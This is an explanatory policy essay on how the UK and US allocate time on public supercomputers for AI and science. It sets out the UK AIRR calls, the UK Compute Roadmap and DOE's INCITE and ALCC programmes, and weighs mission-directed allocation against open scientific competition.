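# How governments direct public computing power to chosen missions, and what the record shows

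## Public compute and how governments steer it

Public compute is processing power that a government owns or pays for and makes available to users it selects, for calculations that include training and running AI models. Most of it is in supercomputers, which link thousands of processors to work on one problem. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The US Department of Energy runs Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. European states pool machines through a joint body, EuroHPC, which has offered some of that capacity for AI training since 2024, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

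Governments allocate public compute through a mix of open competition and mission steering. Open competition awards compute across all fields, mainly on experts' judgement of scientific merit. Mission steering awards it to projects because they serve a goal the government has named, such as fusion power, drug discovery or a stronger national AI industry. Several governments have recently shifted towards missions. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to target compute at the country's "highest-impact research and innovation priorities".

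The public share of AI supercomputing is also shrinking. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance counted in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) for 2019, and about 15% for 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and may be higher because companies publish less about their systems. Public bodies can rent some of that private capacity, but researchers who cannot afford to rent depend on time on public machines, and the rules for awarding that time determine much of what they can attempt.

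### How operators count machine time

The basic unit of computing time is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor (GPU), the chip most used for AI, running for one hour. Operators of large machines often count in node-hours instead. A node is a unit of the supercomputer that usually holds several processors, and a node-hour is one node running for an hour. Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, so one GPU running for an hour counts as 0.25 node-hours, according to *How Isambard works* by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS).

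Node-hours on different machines are not directly comparable. A Frontier node has four accelerators with two chips in each, so a programmer can treat it as having eight GPUs, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. Even GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, because one chip may do several times the work of another.

Both units measure what a project has reserved, which can differ greatly from what it has done. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organisations that run or fund research computing, including the government team responsible for AIRR. They found that operators almost always charge for reserved time, even when the chips sit idle, which rewards users who ask for more than they need. One director told them that the science obtained from an allocation (a fixed amount of machine time awarded for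 a set period) was "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used". The sample is small, but the complaint came up at every operator, which is a reason to be wary of any programme that reports hours awarded as if they were results.

### Why governments award time instead of selling it

Commercial cloud companies sell computing by the hour, and a government could do the same. Most university computing centres once charged their average cost, so prices were high when the machine stood half empty and low when the queue was long. In 1968 *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services* argued for prices that rose with demand and with how quickly the user wanted an answer, because they would make better use of both the computer and the users' time.

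Governments mostly allocate computing time for open research by merit rather than ability to pay. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its facilities allocate time by merit review, charge nothing to users who intend to publish, and recover the full cost from those who keep their results private. The reasoning is that a scientist's ability to pay is a poor guide to the value of a finding that everyone can use. The sums are also large. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) puts the average award from INCITE, DOE's main open competition for supercomputer time, at the equivalent of several million dollars. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes the commercial cloud as prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research, because cloud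 companies build to the security and reliability standards that online commerce needs.

When computing time is free, researchers request more than is available. Applicants to INCITE for 2026 requested about 2.2 times the hours available on Frontier and 1.8 times those on Aurora. Programs must then reject some good projects, and whoever writes the selection criteria can use them to favor a national priority.

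Prices still play a limited role in allocating public compute. A small British firm using AIRR must cover part of its project's cost, because the free compute may make up at most 70% of eligible costs in a feasibility study and 45% in later-stage development. On Isambard-AI, node-hours work as a kind of currency. Users who want a node quickly for interactive work can use a small separate pool, where node-hours are counted at one and a half times the usual rate, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*.

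### One application, from call to use

In summer 2026, a university group that wanted to train a model to predict how materials behave inside a fusion reactor could have applied to the *AI open access call* run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. The call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over six or twelve months.

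Before anyone applied, the government had limited its "open" call to six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The fusion group qualifies easily, while a group that studies the history of language would have to apply under AI for scientific discovery. That area is fairly broad, since it includes new algorithms and AI-assisted ways of working.

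UKRI staff check that the group is eligible and within the call's remit. Then the applicants review each other. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each receives up to five rival proposals and has three to four weeks to rate them from one to five stars. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own application. UKRI splits reviewers into pools so that nobody's scores can affect their own ranking. The method spares officials from recruiting a panel. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that a round of allocation reviews could take 60 to 100 person-hours, and that this work limited how far they could scale up more than hardware did.

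Reviewers judge proposals on four criteria: alignment with the priority areas and credible research outcomes; ambition or novelty; evidence that the work needs more computing than the group has had; and attention to ethics. A proposal can fail because its science is weak, even if it is in a priority area such as fusion, or because it fits the priorities poorly.

UKRI sorts the scored applications into three tiers. It allocates hours to the top tier first and then to the middle one until they run out, drawing lots between proposals of similar standing if necessary. Officials from UKRI and the ministry make the final decision and are not bound by the reviewers' star ratings. Successful applicants receive an offer letter and, after some paperwork, a link to the machine. In an earlier AIRR scheme for innovators, UKRI held back the full award until a project had shown that its use of the machine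 was workable, so officials had another chance to refuse it.

A group with an award shares the machine with other users. Its members submit jobs to a program called Slurm, which holds them in a queue until nodes are free. Ordinary jobs can run for at most 24 hours, so a longer training run has to save its progress and rejoin the queue. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* asks projects to spread their use evenly over the award period, and any hours left at the end are lost. Zachariadis and colleagues argue that such rules are policy, because the settings of a shared machine determine who runs jobs and when. UKRI and the ministry can also pause the group's access altogether if a "high priority" project or an urgent national need requires the machine.

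### Five instruments of steering

That one application passed through several of the tools that governments use. There are five main ones.

1. A reserved share is capacity set aside for one body or purpose before others compete for the rest. DSIT guarantees AIRR time to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.
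2. A themed call invites applications only on subjects that the government has picked. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) named fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security.
3. A scoring criterion for priority fit gives a project credit for serving official goals. For the entry-level route in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, assessors look for a clear account of how the project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities.
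4. A discretionary reserve is time that an official or centre director can hand out without a full competition. The directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres control up to 10% of the hours, partly for "strategic center activities", as INCITE (2024) set out in its policies.
5. A right to interrupt lets the government stop or delay projects that already hold awards. The AIRR pause clause is the example.

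The instruments differ in how much they leave to scientific reviewers. An added review criterion leaves the decision to reviewers but favours proposals that serve the mission. A themed call lets reviewers compare proposals freely within a theme they did not choose. When a share of compute is reserved, the holder of the reserve chooses the projects and may use quite different standards. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, for example, lists "strategic relevance to UK capability" and a path to growth alongside technical quality and need for compute.

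Discretionary awards can be much harder for outsiders to see than themed calls, which are public by nature. At NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, the director's reserve is "not generally open to the public" and usually goes to strategic initiatives, according to the centre's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Discretionary awards are often modest, however. A typical discretionary project on Frontier gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, while the average INCITE award there for 2026 was 827,000.

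A government with uncommitted computing hours may not need to interrupt existing users. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the Department of Energy gave 21 projects 2,328,000 node-hours on Summit, then Oak Ridge's leading machine (OLCF, 2021). The hours came through ALCC, a programme that gives weight to the department's priorities.

### Steering time, building machines and funding research

All five instruments allocate time on existing machines. A government can also build a new machine for a mission or fund the research itself, and political announcements tend not to distinguish between the three approaches.

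Building a new supercomputer adds capacity but takes years. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sought a host for a £750 million AI supercomputer, with a first phase due in early 2028 and full service in the 2029/30 financial year. The choice of hardware will affect how the machine can be used, since chips suited to running finished models may be a poor fit for other work, but it will not determine who gets access. The host will run the site while the ministry keeps control of the access policy, so the new machine will need its own rules for allocating time.

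Research funding pays for people, laboratories and data. The White House began the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to join national laboratory computers, data and AI around named challenges, and the mission includes such funding. In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited proposals in 21 areas, with $293.76 million in expected funding, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). An AIRR award carries no money, so the imaginary fusion group must already have its salaries covered. An organisation without specialists may also get little from free computing hours, a point *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) makes about hospitals, municipalities and small firms.

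Some schemes provide staff as well as compute. Argonne's APEX programme gives teams compute, embedded staff and postdoctoral researchers, according to ALCF, the laboratory's computing centre. When such a scheme succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the compute contributed.

When a machine is full, giving hours to a mission takes them from other users. Building a new machine avoids this, but it uses money that could have paid for something else.

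### What an award amounts to on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply at most about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran for all 8,760 hours. Maintenance and faults lower the actual figure.

| Amount of time | GPU-hours | Node-hours | Share of a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry award | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.02% |
| Smallest award in the 2026 open access call | 50,000 | 12,500 | 0.1% |
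| Largest award in that call | 1,400,000 | 350,000 | 2.9% |
| Whole budget of that call | 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 17% |

The largest award equals about 160 chips running continuously for a year. An entry award, which the user must spend within three months, keeps fewer than five chips busy, or a little over one node. A few big projects can use most of a call's computing time. Five awards at the maximum would take 7 million of the 8 million GPU-hours, while the full 8 million would cover 160 projects at the minimum. A government that prefers large projects will therefore support far fewer of them, whatever their subject.

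### The positions and the questions that divide them

Supporters of mission steering argue that public compute is a scarce national asset, and that an elected government should direct it to the goals it judges most important. Defenders of open competition think experts who compare proposals from every field will find better science than officials who choose the fields in advance. Advocates of a safety reserve want a protected share for research on the risks of advanced AI, because they expect markets and ordinary competitions to support too little of it. Sceptics of public compute doubt that governments should buy so much of it, since the machines age quickly and the benefits may go to firms that are already strong.

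They part on five questions of fact:

1. Results: have computing programmes with a named mission delivered what their sponsors promised, and more than open competition would have done with the same hours?
2. Displacement: what work is lost when compute, money or people move to a mission?
3. Safety access: can researchers who study the risks of advanced AI get enough time, and does steering help or hinder them?
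4. Concentration: does steered compute spread capability to new users, or add to what leading institutions and companies already have?
5. Models trained: what kinds of AI model do people build on public machines, and how close do these come to the most capable commercial ones?

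## The case for directing compute to national missions

British officials and their advisers set out an unusually full version of this case in 2025, when they planned the expansion of AIRR. They argued that public compute is scarce and that some important problems need a great deal of it at once, so spreading it thinly leaves those problems unsolved even if the machines are in constant use. They also argued that an elected government may decide what the machines are for, because the public pays for them. They concluded that the government should name a few goals and give large awards to the projects that serve them best.

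### Scarcity and the size of awards

Reviewing Britain's needs for DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the entrepreneur Matt Clifford expected publicly controlled compute to be the smallest part of the country's supply, behind private data centres at home and capacity abroad. He thought the state should still have some, so that it could move quickly on national priorities and keep critical services running if the market broke down. If he is right, there is little point in a public machine that does what a commercial cloud would have done.

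There is good evidence that demand exceeds supply. DSIT (2025), in the evidence annex to its compute roadmap, reported that researchers had oversubscribed UKRI's AI cluster by 350% in the previous year. It also put the price of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at up to £36,000. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much if it ran without a break and served nobody else.

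However, requests for free compute overstate the need for it. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants London Economics found AIRR had met demand during its first phase. The consultants saw signs of strain only later, as further allocations went out, particularly to start-ups through Sovereign AI. Steering therefore caused some of the scarcity that supporters cite as a reason for it.

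DSIT argues that some problems need very large awards, and its most detailed example is RETFound, a model for diagnosing eye disease from scans. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained it on 1.6 million images, using 8 to 16 GPUs for a month. They were short of compute and had to store the data securely, so they shrank the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128. They also processed fewer images at a time, which slowed the training.

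Sixteen GPUs running for a month use nearly 12,000 GPU-hours, about the size of an entry award under UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route*. But the original images had 61 times as many pixels. If the computing needed grew in proportion, training on the full-size images would have taken roughly 360,000 to 710,000 GPU-hours on the same chips. This estimate is crude, and Isambard-AI's newer chips would need fewer hours, but it suggests that a useful medical model can need far more computing than an entry award provides. DSIT did not report how much sharper images would have improved the diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the extra hours would have been worth it.

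Clifford warned that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact". Whether this is right depends on how a project's value grows with the GPU-hours it receives. Let f(h) be the value of a project that receives h GPU-hours. If a funder divides a budget of H GPU-hours equally among n similar projects, the total value is n × f(H/n). If each extra hour adds less value than the one before, the total rises with n, and thin spreading is the best policy. But if a project produces nothing below some minimum number of hours, any smaller award is wasted.

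Suppose a useful model takes 400,000 GPU-hours to train. A budget of 8 million GPU-hours is enough to train 20. A funder who wants to be fair and gives 200,000 hours each to 40 teams ends up with no useful models. Most projects probably have both a minimum useful size and diminishing returns beyond it, so the best award size is the one that gives the most value per hour. That size will differ a lot between, say, a team training a large model from scratch and a team adapting a finished one.

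Scarcity and minimum sizes are reasons to make some awards large, but not to favour one subject over another, such as fusion over linguistics. An open competition can also make large awards, as INCITE does on Frontier. The case for missions therefore needs a further reason for the government to choose the subject.

### Why a government would name the goal

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known argument in *Mission-Oriented Research and Innovation in the European Union* (2018), a report for the European Commission. She argued that innovation has a direction as well as a speed, and that governments can influence the direction by setting a problem and inviting many organisations to solve it. The standard example is the Apollo programme, which required new work in fields from aeronautics to textiles that no single industry would have organised.

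Something similar may hold for compute. Companies buy it for work they can sell, and scientists tend to choose problems that their own discipline rewards. Modelling how materials behave inside a fusion reactor takes physicists, materials scientists, machine-learning engineers and data that may sit in several laboratories. If the government names fusion as a goal, these people and laboratories all have a reason to plan around it. Clifford wanted AIRR to become a set of "mission-oriented clusters" that combined compute with data and talent, and proposed offering access to proprietary data sets along with computing time. The best argument for naming a subject seems to be that the same computing hours are worth more to a team that also has the data and the people.

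Supporters also make a democratic argument. Specialists can judge which of two fusion proposals is better, but they have no particular authority on whether fusion matters more than eye disease. Somebody has to make such a judgement, openly or not, whenever proposals from different fields compete for one machine. A minister who makes it must answer to Parliament and can lose office over the decision.

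That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks scientists can allocate compute without setting priorities. It is a weaker defence of any particular list of priorities, since few voters have a view on quantum technology and no election was decided by it. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has taken over DSIT's role in AIRR. Awards last a year at most, so new ministers can change the goals quickly. That helps accountability but could disrupt fusion research, which takes decades.

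Writers on mission-oriented innovation attach conditions to their support. Mazzucato wanted a mission to matter to the public, to have a measurable target and a deadline, and to be ambitious but realistic. She also wanted it to involve several disciplines and leave room for competing bottom-up solutions. Dominique Foray, David Mowery and Richard Nelson were more cautious in *Public R&D and Social Challenges* (2012). They doubted that Apollo or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a good model for problems such as climate change. The government was in effect the only customer for the result of both programmes. A new energy technology has to suit many different users, who can refuse to buy it, so a programme needs a variety of approaches and must support adoption as well as research.

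AIRR meets some of these conditions. UKRI asks for teams that cross disciplines and sectors, and it supports several projects in each round, which leaves room for rival approaches. But the priority areas in its calls are fields of research, such as "fusion energy", which has no target or deadline. A mission in Mazzucato's sense might be to build a power plant that supplies the grid by a certain year. Without a target, officials will find it hard to tell whether a mission is working or when to end it. The calls also provide no money, so any help with adoption has to come from another programme.

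### The UK Compute Roadmap

DSIT turned the argument into policy with the UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025. It wrote that past allocation had been slow and fragmented, and had "prioritised system utilisation over outcomes". Utilisation is the share of time a machine is in use. A centre can push it close to 100% by running thousands of small jobs, even if none of them leads to a discovery.

The complaint is plausible, and it matches what operators told Zachariadis and colleagues about the loose link between computing hours and scientific results. But DSIT gave no figures to show how much better the outcomes could have been. Utilisation also has a great advantage as a measure because an operator can check it every day, whereas the outcome of a fusion project may not be clear for ten years.

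UKRI has continued to rely on measures of use. Its guidance for the earlier Innovator call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, gave a project that had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours as an example of one that had proved feasible. The guidance for the 2026 open access call includes usage quotas but no measure of results.

DSIT then set out five principles for the new system:

- "Backing our national priorities" means supporting projects that fit the government's plans.
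- "Big bets over small wins" favours large research programmes that could transform a field.
- "Moving fast, to ensure we don't miss out" promises quick decisions when an ambitious project comes along.
- "Inclusivity, but not equality" lets anyone apply but gives more to projects with credible plans, clear outcomes and AI at their core.
- "Acting fast in times of crisis" covers urgent needs such as threats to public health or security.

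The fourth principle is the most candid, because DSIT wrote plainly that it would not spread capacity thinly. Many public programmes claim to be both open and selective without admitting that one limits the other. It is hard to see how officials should combine this principle with the second, on clear outcomes. Clear outcomes are easiest to promise for work that extends existing knowledge, while the projects most likely to transform a field often have unpredictable results. DSIT did not rank the two principles, so reviewers have to decide which counts for more.

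The roadmap divided AIRR's capacity into three tracks. The general-use track offers shorter awards to a wide range of users through a simple application, and is meant to attract newcomers and early-stage ideas. The mission-driven research track gives medium- to long-term access through calls with set themes. The third track reserves capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit.

DSIT did not fix the size of each track, so the balance between them depends on how much compute officials allocate to each call. In late 2025, the first mission-driven call had 8 million GPU-hours, and the Innovator call, part of the general-use track, had 2 million.

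### From the first calls to open access

On 30 June 2025, shortly before it published the roadmap, the UK government opened a themed call as a pilot for the Sovereign AI Unit. It invited researchers in universities and public laboratories to propose short projects for Isambard-AI. They had one week to answer 17 questions, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the answers. Applicants had to show that they had the expertise but lacked the compute. A one-week deadline suits groups that already have a plan and the staff to carry it out.

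On 21 November the government announced the AI for Science call in *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) as the first mission-driven research call under the roadmap. Researchers had a month to apply. UKRI explained its choice of fields in its own notice of the call, *AIRR compute opportunity*. Britain could not lead the world in everything, so UKRI had looked for existing national strength, a fit with wider government strategy, and a good chance that AI would speed up progress. These criteria produced the five named fields, from fusion to quantum technology, that the open access call later reused. UKRI added a sixth area, AI-driven research and discovery, which covered new models that could eventually help automate science.

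The Innovator call, which ran at about the same time, had no list of priority fields. Reviewers considered whether a project could advance AI research, whether it would build capacity in the wider AI community, and whether the applicant had justified the computing hours requested. UKRI said it was "particularly keen" on projects that served the government's five missions, which ranged from economic growth to safer streets, but it did not list this among the criteria.

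| Call | Budget (GPU-hours) | Hours per project | Projects the budget could cover | Subjects | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science, late 2025 | 8 million | 200,000 to 1 million | 8 to 40 | Five named fields, plus AI-driven discovery | Two appointed panellists |
| Innovator, late 2025 | 2 million | 50,000 to 150,000 | 13 to 40 | Any AI research or development within AIRR's remit | Fellow applicants |
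| AI open access, summer 2026 | 8 million | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 5 to 160 | Six priority areas | Fellow applicants |

The 2026 open access call combined parts of the AI for Science and Innovator competitions. It kept the six priority areas from AI for Science and moved the Innovator topics, such as new algorithms and early AI products, into one of them. It took its four criteria almost word for word from AI for Science, so every applicant now has to show alignment with a priority area. A mid-sized project outside the six areas could have entered the Innovator competition in 2025 but could not enter the 2026 call. In practice, many such projects could still enter under "AI for scientific discovery" if applicants described them suitably.

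The range of award sizes widened. The maximum rose from the equivalent of about 230 chips running nonstop for six months to about 320, and projects could choose to take a year instead. The minimum fell to a quarter of what AI for Science had required, and UKRI asked for "high-impact projects of all scales". This differs considerably from "Big bets over small wins" and is arguably better, since nobody knows in advance how large the best award in each field would be.

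Each application began with an online form and an attached document. A project lead could make only one application, but an organisation could support any number. Reviewers scored the answers to the assessment questions in the document, but not the part of the form where applicants stated how many hours they wanted. The criteria covered whether progress depended on having more compute but, unlike the Innovator rules, did not separately cover whether the amount was appropriate. This is a strange omission for a programme that wants to use scarce hours well, especially when the hours are free.

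The applicants who reviewed these answers could receive requests of very different sizes but had to rate them all on the same scale. The top rating was for applications that met every criterion exceptionally well, and the lowest was for those that met none adequately. The UK government advised reviewers to write at least 250 words and banned them from using AI tools to do it. It could also reject the application of anyone who consistently gave poor scores without good reason, since applicants might otherwise mark down their rivals.

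When UKRI drew lots between close competitors, it included only applications above a quality threshold. A handful of reviews cannot reliably show which of two good proposals is better, and a random draw does not rely on them to do so. It also leaves less room for favouritism.

UKRI gave each review pool its own share of the budget, so an application in a strong pool could lose while a slightly weaker one in another pool succeeded.

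The call closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could begin 38 days later, on 24 August. Review could take more than half of that time. The roadmap's promise of speed has had its clearest effect here, and applicants made this speed possible by working as unpaid reviewers.

The pause clause is broader than the roadmap's principle on crises, which covers only urgent needs. The clause also applies to "high priority" projects, so officials could interrupt a cancer project for a fusion project they considered more important, even without an emergency. UKRI and BIST promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The earlier AI for Science and Innovator calls included the same power.

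### Whether officials can choose well

The premise most open to doubt is that officials will pick good goals. They have to guess which fields will benefit most from AI, and the evidence changes quickly. The consultancy Technopolis looked at five years of publications for BIST and found that AI use, or at least mentions of it, grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. It concluded that future demand would probably be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains", as Salmon reported. Percentages like this can reflect a low starting point, and a historian who uses AI to read old letters may need very little computing time. The finding is a good reason to revise the list of six areas often, though it does not show that the current ones are wrong.

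Industry lobbying may also sway officials' choice of missions. Companies that sell chips or want free access to them have an interest in what a government counts as a national priority, and a broad goal such as "sovereign capability" can be interpreted to cover many projects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, advises governments to insulate their compute strategies from this lobbying.

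UKRI's own test for choosing fields gives some protection, because outsiders can check existing strength. But a new field has no record of national strength, so a government that had applied this test in 2010 might well have passed over deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI.

Supporters reasonably reply to these objections that officials choose the goals and experts choose the projects. A minister does not need to understand plasma physics to decide that the country wants fusion power, and a poor choice of field will do limited damage if scientists still select the best work within it. Britain's Higher Education and Research Act 2017 contains a similar division. It sets out the Haldane principle, under which funders should decide on individual proposals after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review.

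AIRR's published rules only partly support this reply. AI for Science provides the strongest support, because UKRI appointed independent panellists with knowledge of AI, science or high-performance computing. In the open access call, applicants review each other's proposals and, according to the guidance, may receive some from outside their discipline. For the Innovator call, UKRI stated in *AIRR access* (2025) that it would not match proposals to reviewers by expertise.

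Review by applicants gives each proposal more readers, which evens out individual mistakes. If every applicant reads five proposals, each proposal gets about five readers, compared with two under AI for Science. Most applicants will also know from experience what it takes to run a large job on GPUs. They are less able to judge whether a claim about protein chemistry is credible, and the first criterion includes "highly credible research outcomes".

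That criterion also covers alignment with the priority areas, and reviewers give each application one overall star rating, so nobody can tell from the scores whether a proposal lost because its science was weak or because it did not suit the government's goals. In theory, reviewers take those goals as given and judge only the science, but here they judge both at once.

Officials also help choose projects. UKRI shares the applications with the ministry so that it can "participate in the assessment process", and a joint team from the two bodies makes the final decision. Their role may be mostly routine, since someone has to add up the hours, apply subsidy law and look for security problems. The tiers and lotteries also suggest that UKRI means to follow the reviewers most of the time. But the rules do not limit the team to such checks or require it to explain a decision to override the reviewers.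 UKRI also reserves the right to change the assessment process as needed.

In the dedicated track, goals and projects are not decided separately, because AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit each set their own goals and pick their own projects. DSIT argued that this gives both bodies flexibility while keeping them accountable for how they use the compute. AISI tests models as part of its own work, and an outside panel choosing its projects might be slow and would have to see sensitive plans. The argument is less obvious for the Sovereign AI Unit, which gives compute to private companies.

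Clifford's action plan had proposed a different answer to the problem of judgement. It recommended appointing "AIRR programme directors" with a clear mission and a lot of freedom, who could quickly give large amounts of compute to promising projects. The role was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research. The director chooses projects personally, and the safeguard is their knowledge of the field. They can back an odd idea that cautious reviewers would give three stars. But the approach depends heavily on appointing the right person, and a bad director could waste a year of computing time before anyone noticed.

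Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in the government's response and agreed to take its recommendations forward. But in all three research calls, the government set the goals, peers reviewed the applications, and a team of officials, rather than a programme director, made the final decision. This is more cautious than Clifford's proposal, and it gives officials more say over individual projects than the supporters' reply implies. UKRI could show how much the officials' role matters by publishing how often the final awards differed from the reviewers' tiers, and why.

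## The case for open scientific competition

Defenders of open competition think British officials decide too much before reviewers see any proposals. In their view, a funder allocating computing time should invite proposals from every field and let experts choose the best. They argue that nobody can predict well where useful discoveries will come from, that specialists judge research better than ministers do, and that stable rules protect long projects from changes of government.

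### Bush, Polanyi and the Haldane principle

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, made the classic case in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to President Truman. Bush argued that new industries, weapons and medical treatments depend on a stock of basic knowledge, and that scientists add to it fastest when they choose their own problems. Medical advances had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", so a government that paid only for research on a particular disease might miss the knowledge needed to cure it. Bush also warned that applied research drives out pure research unless policy prevents it, because applied work promises quicker results. He called for a new agency with stable funding over many years.

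Congress passed a bill along these lines in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it, objecting that it would hand public money and national policy to people who were in effect private citizens. This democratic argument for missions is about as old as the modern case against them. When Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, it let the president appoint the director.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain in *The Republic of Science* (1962) how research could be well organised with nobody in charge. He imagined a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes a few pieces away to study alone, the group gets nowhere, and if one person plans every move, the group can work only as fast as that person can think. They do best working in sight of one another, so that each can look for the step that somebody else's piece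 has just made possible. Scientists work in much the same way when they publish, because each can see what the others have found and build on it.

Polanyi also proposed a way for a funder to compare astronomy with biochemistry. No scientist understands all of science, but each understands one field and something of its neighbours. He thought these overlapping judgements could maintain common standards across science, and that funders should use them to divide money between fields until the last pound did equal good in each. The same condition applies to computing time. Suppose field i gets hᵢ hours and produces value fᵢ(hᵢ), with each extra hour adding less than the one before. A fixed budget of hours then does the most good when the value of one more hour, fᵢ′(hᵢ), is equal in every field that receives any. A minister who reserves a block of hours for fusion has to guess how many hours would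 meet this condition.

Polanyi illustrated how hard it is to foresee the uses of science by recalling a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell could not think of any practical application of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded that summer. The story also supports the case for missions, since it took one, the Manhattan Project, to turn the physics into a weapon.

Open competition for a single national supercomputer is closer to central planning by scientists than to Polanyi's republic of science. His account depends on many people making independent choices, but one committee decides who uses the machine, and a team it turns down may have no alternative.

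Britain's version of the idea is called the Haldane principle, after Viscount Haldane, who chaired a committee on the machinery of government in 1918. The committee thought that departments should control the research they needed for their own work, and that a body outside their daily pressures should be responsible for research of general use. The historian David Edgerton argued in *The "Haldane Principle" and Other Invented Traditions in Science Policy* (2009) that the committee never set out the principle, and that politicians attached Haldane's name to it in the 1960s.

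The Haldane principle, as now worded in the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, covers only decisions on individual proposals. Ministers must have regard to it when they fund or direct UKRI, but they remain free to favour particular fields, so AIRR's six priority areas seem compatible with the Act. A decision by officials on a single project also seems compatible, provided that somebody evaluated the project first. Haldane therefore offers little support to anyone who wants Britain to award compute across all fields, and they have to argue from Bush or Polanyi instead.

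### Whether unplanned research pays off

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to measure how much undirected science contributes to useful technology, and reached opposite conclusions. In Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised in 1967, the Department of Defense traced about 700 research events behind 20 weapon systems and attributed 0.3% of the events to undirected science. A year later the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published TRACES, a study for the NSF of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. About 70% of the key events behind these innovations came from research with no mission.

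Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor, but the two also looked back over different periods, about 20 years for Hindsight and 50 or more for TRACES, so both could be right. Missions may be good at using knowledge from the previous two decades, while research without a mission supplies the knowledge for later missions. That would be a reason to fund both, but it gives little guidance on how to divide time on a particular computer, which will probably be scrapped before anyone knows what the basic research done on it was useful for.

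### How the Department of Energy divides its machines

The US Department of Energy uses both open competition and mission steering. According to the Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities*, its allocation policy aims to support the office's "mission critical" projects and to give substantial allocations, through peer review, to a small number of high-impact projects from the open science community. On Frontier and Aurora, the usual split is 60% for INCITE, 30% for ALCC and 10% for the directors of the two centres. NERSC, the department's third centre, has a different arrangement.

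| Route | Share of time | Who makes the awards | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | Managers of the two centres, after outside peer review | Potential impact and need for a very large machine |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% at all three centres | Department officials, after outside peer review | Research quality, official priorities and computing plan |
| Directors' discretion | Up to 10% of Frontier and Aurora | Centre directors | Strategic value and feasibility |
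| NERSC mission science | 80% of NERSC | Department programme managers | Interest to an Office of Science programme |
| NERSC director's reserve | 10% of NERSC | NERSC | Strategic, innovative or challenging research |

INCITE comes closest to what Bush and Polanyi wanted. Researchers from any country can apply, whoever funds them. For the 2026 awards, 109 experts sat on panels organized by discipline. One primary and two secondary reviewers study each proposal before the panel meets to rate and rank them all. Reviewers use the 2027 questionnaire (INCITE, 2026) to assess how important the problem is, how likely the project is to make a high-impact advance with a large allocation, and how it compares with other research in merit and originality. They also judge whether the team has requested a reasonable amount of computing time, a criterion that AIRR's 2026 call left out.

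Staff at the computing centres separately assess whether each team's software is ready for the machine. An awards committee of INCITE's manager and the two centres' directors, science directors and senior managers then selects the projects. The committee starts from the panels' rankings but can weigh other factors, such as bringing in underrepresented communities, and it can trim requests to fit more projects in. The department has to approve every project.

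Specialists decide which astrophysics proposal is best, but laboratory managers decide how much astrophysics to support compared with biology. The managers know the machines very well, but they are not experts in most of the fields, and nobody elected them. INCITE therefore does not really replace ministers with specialists in the choice between fields.

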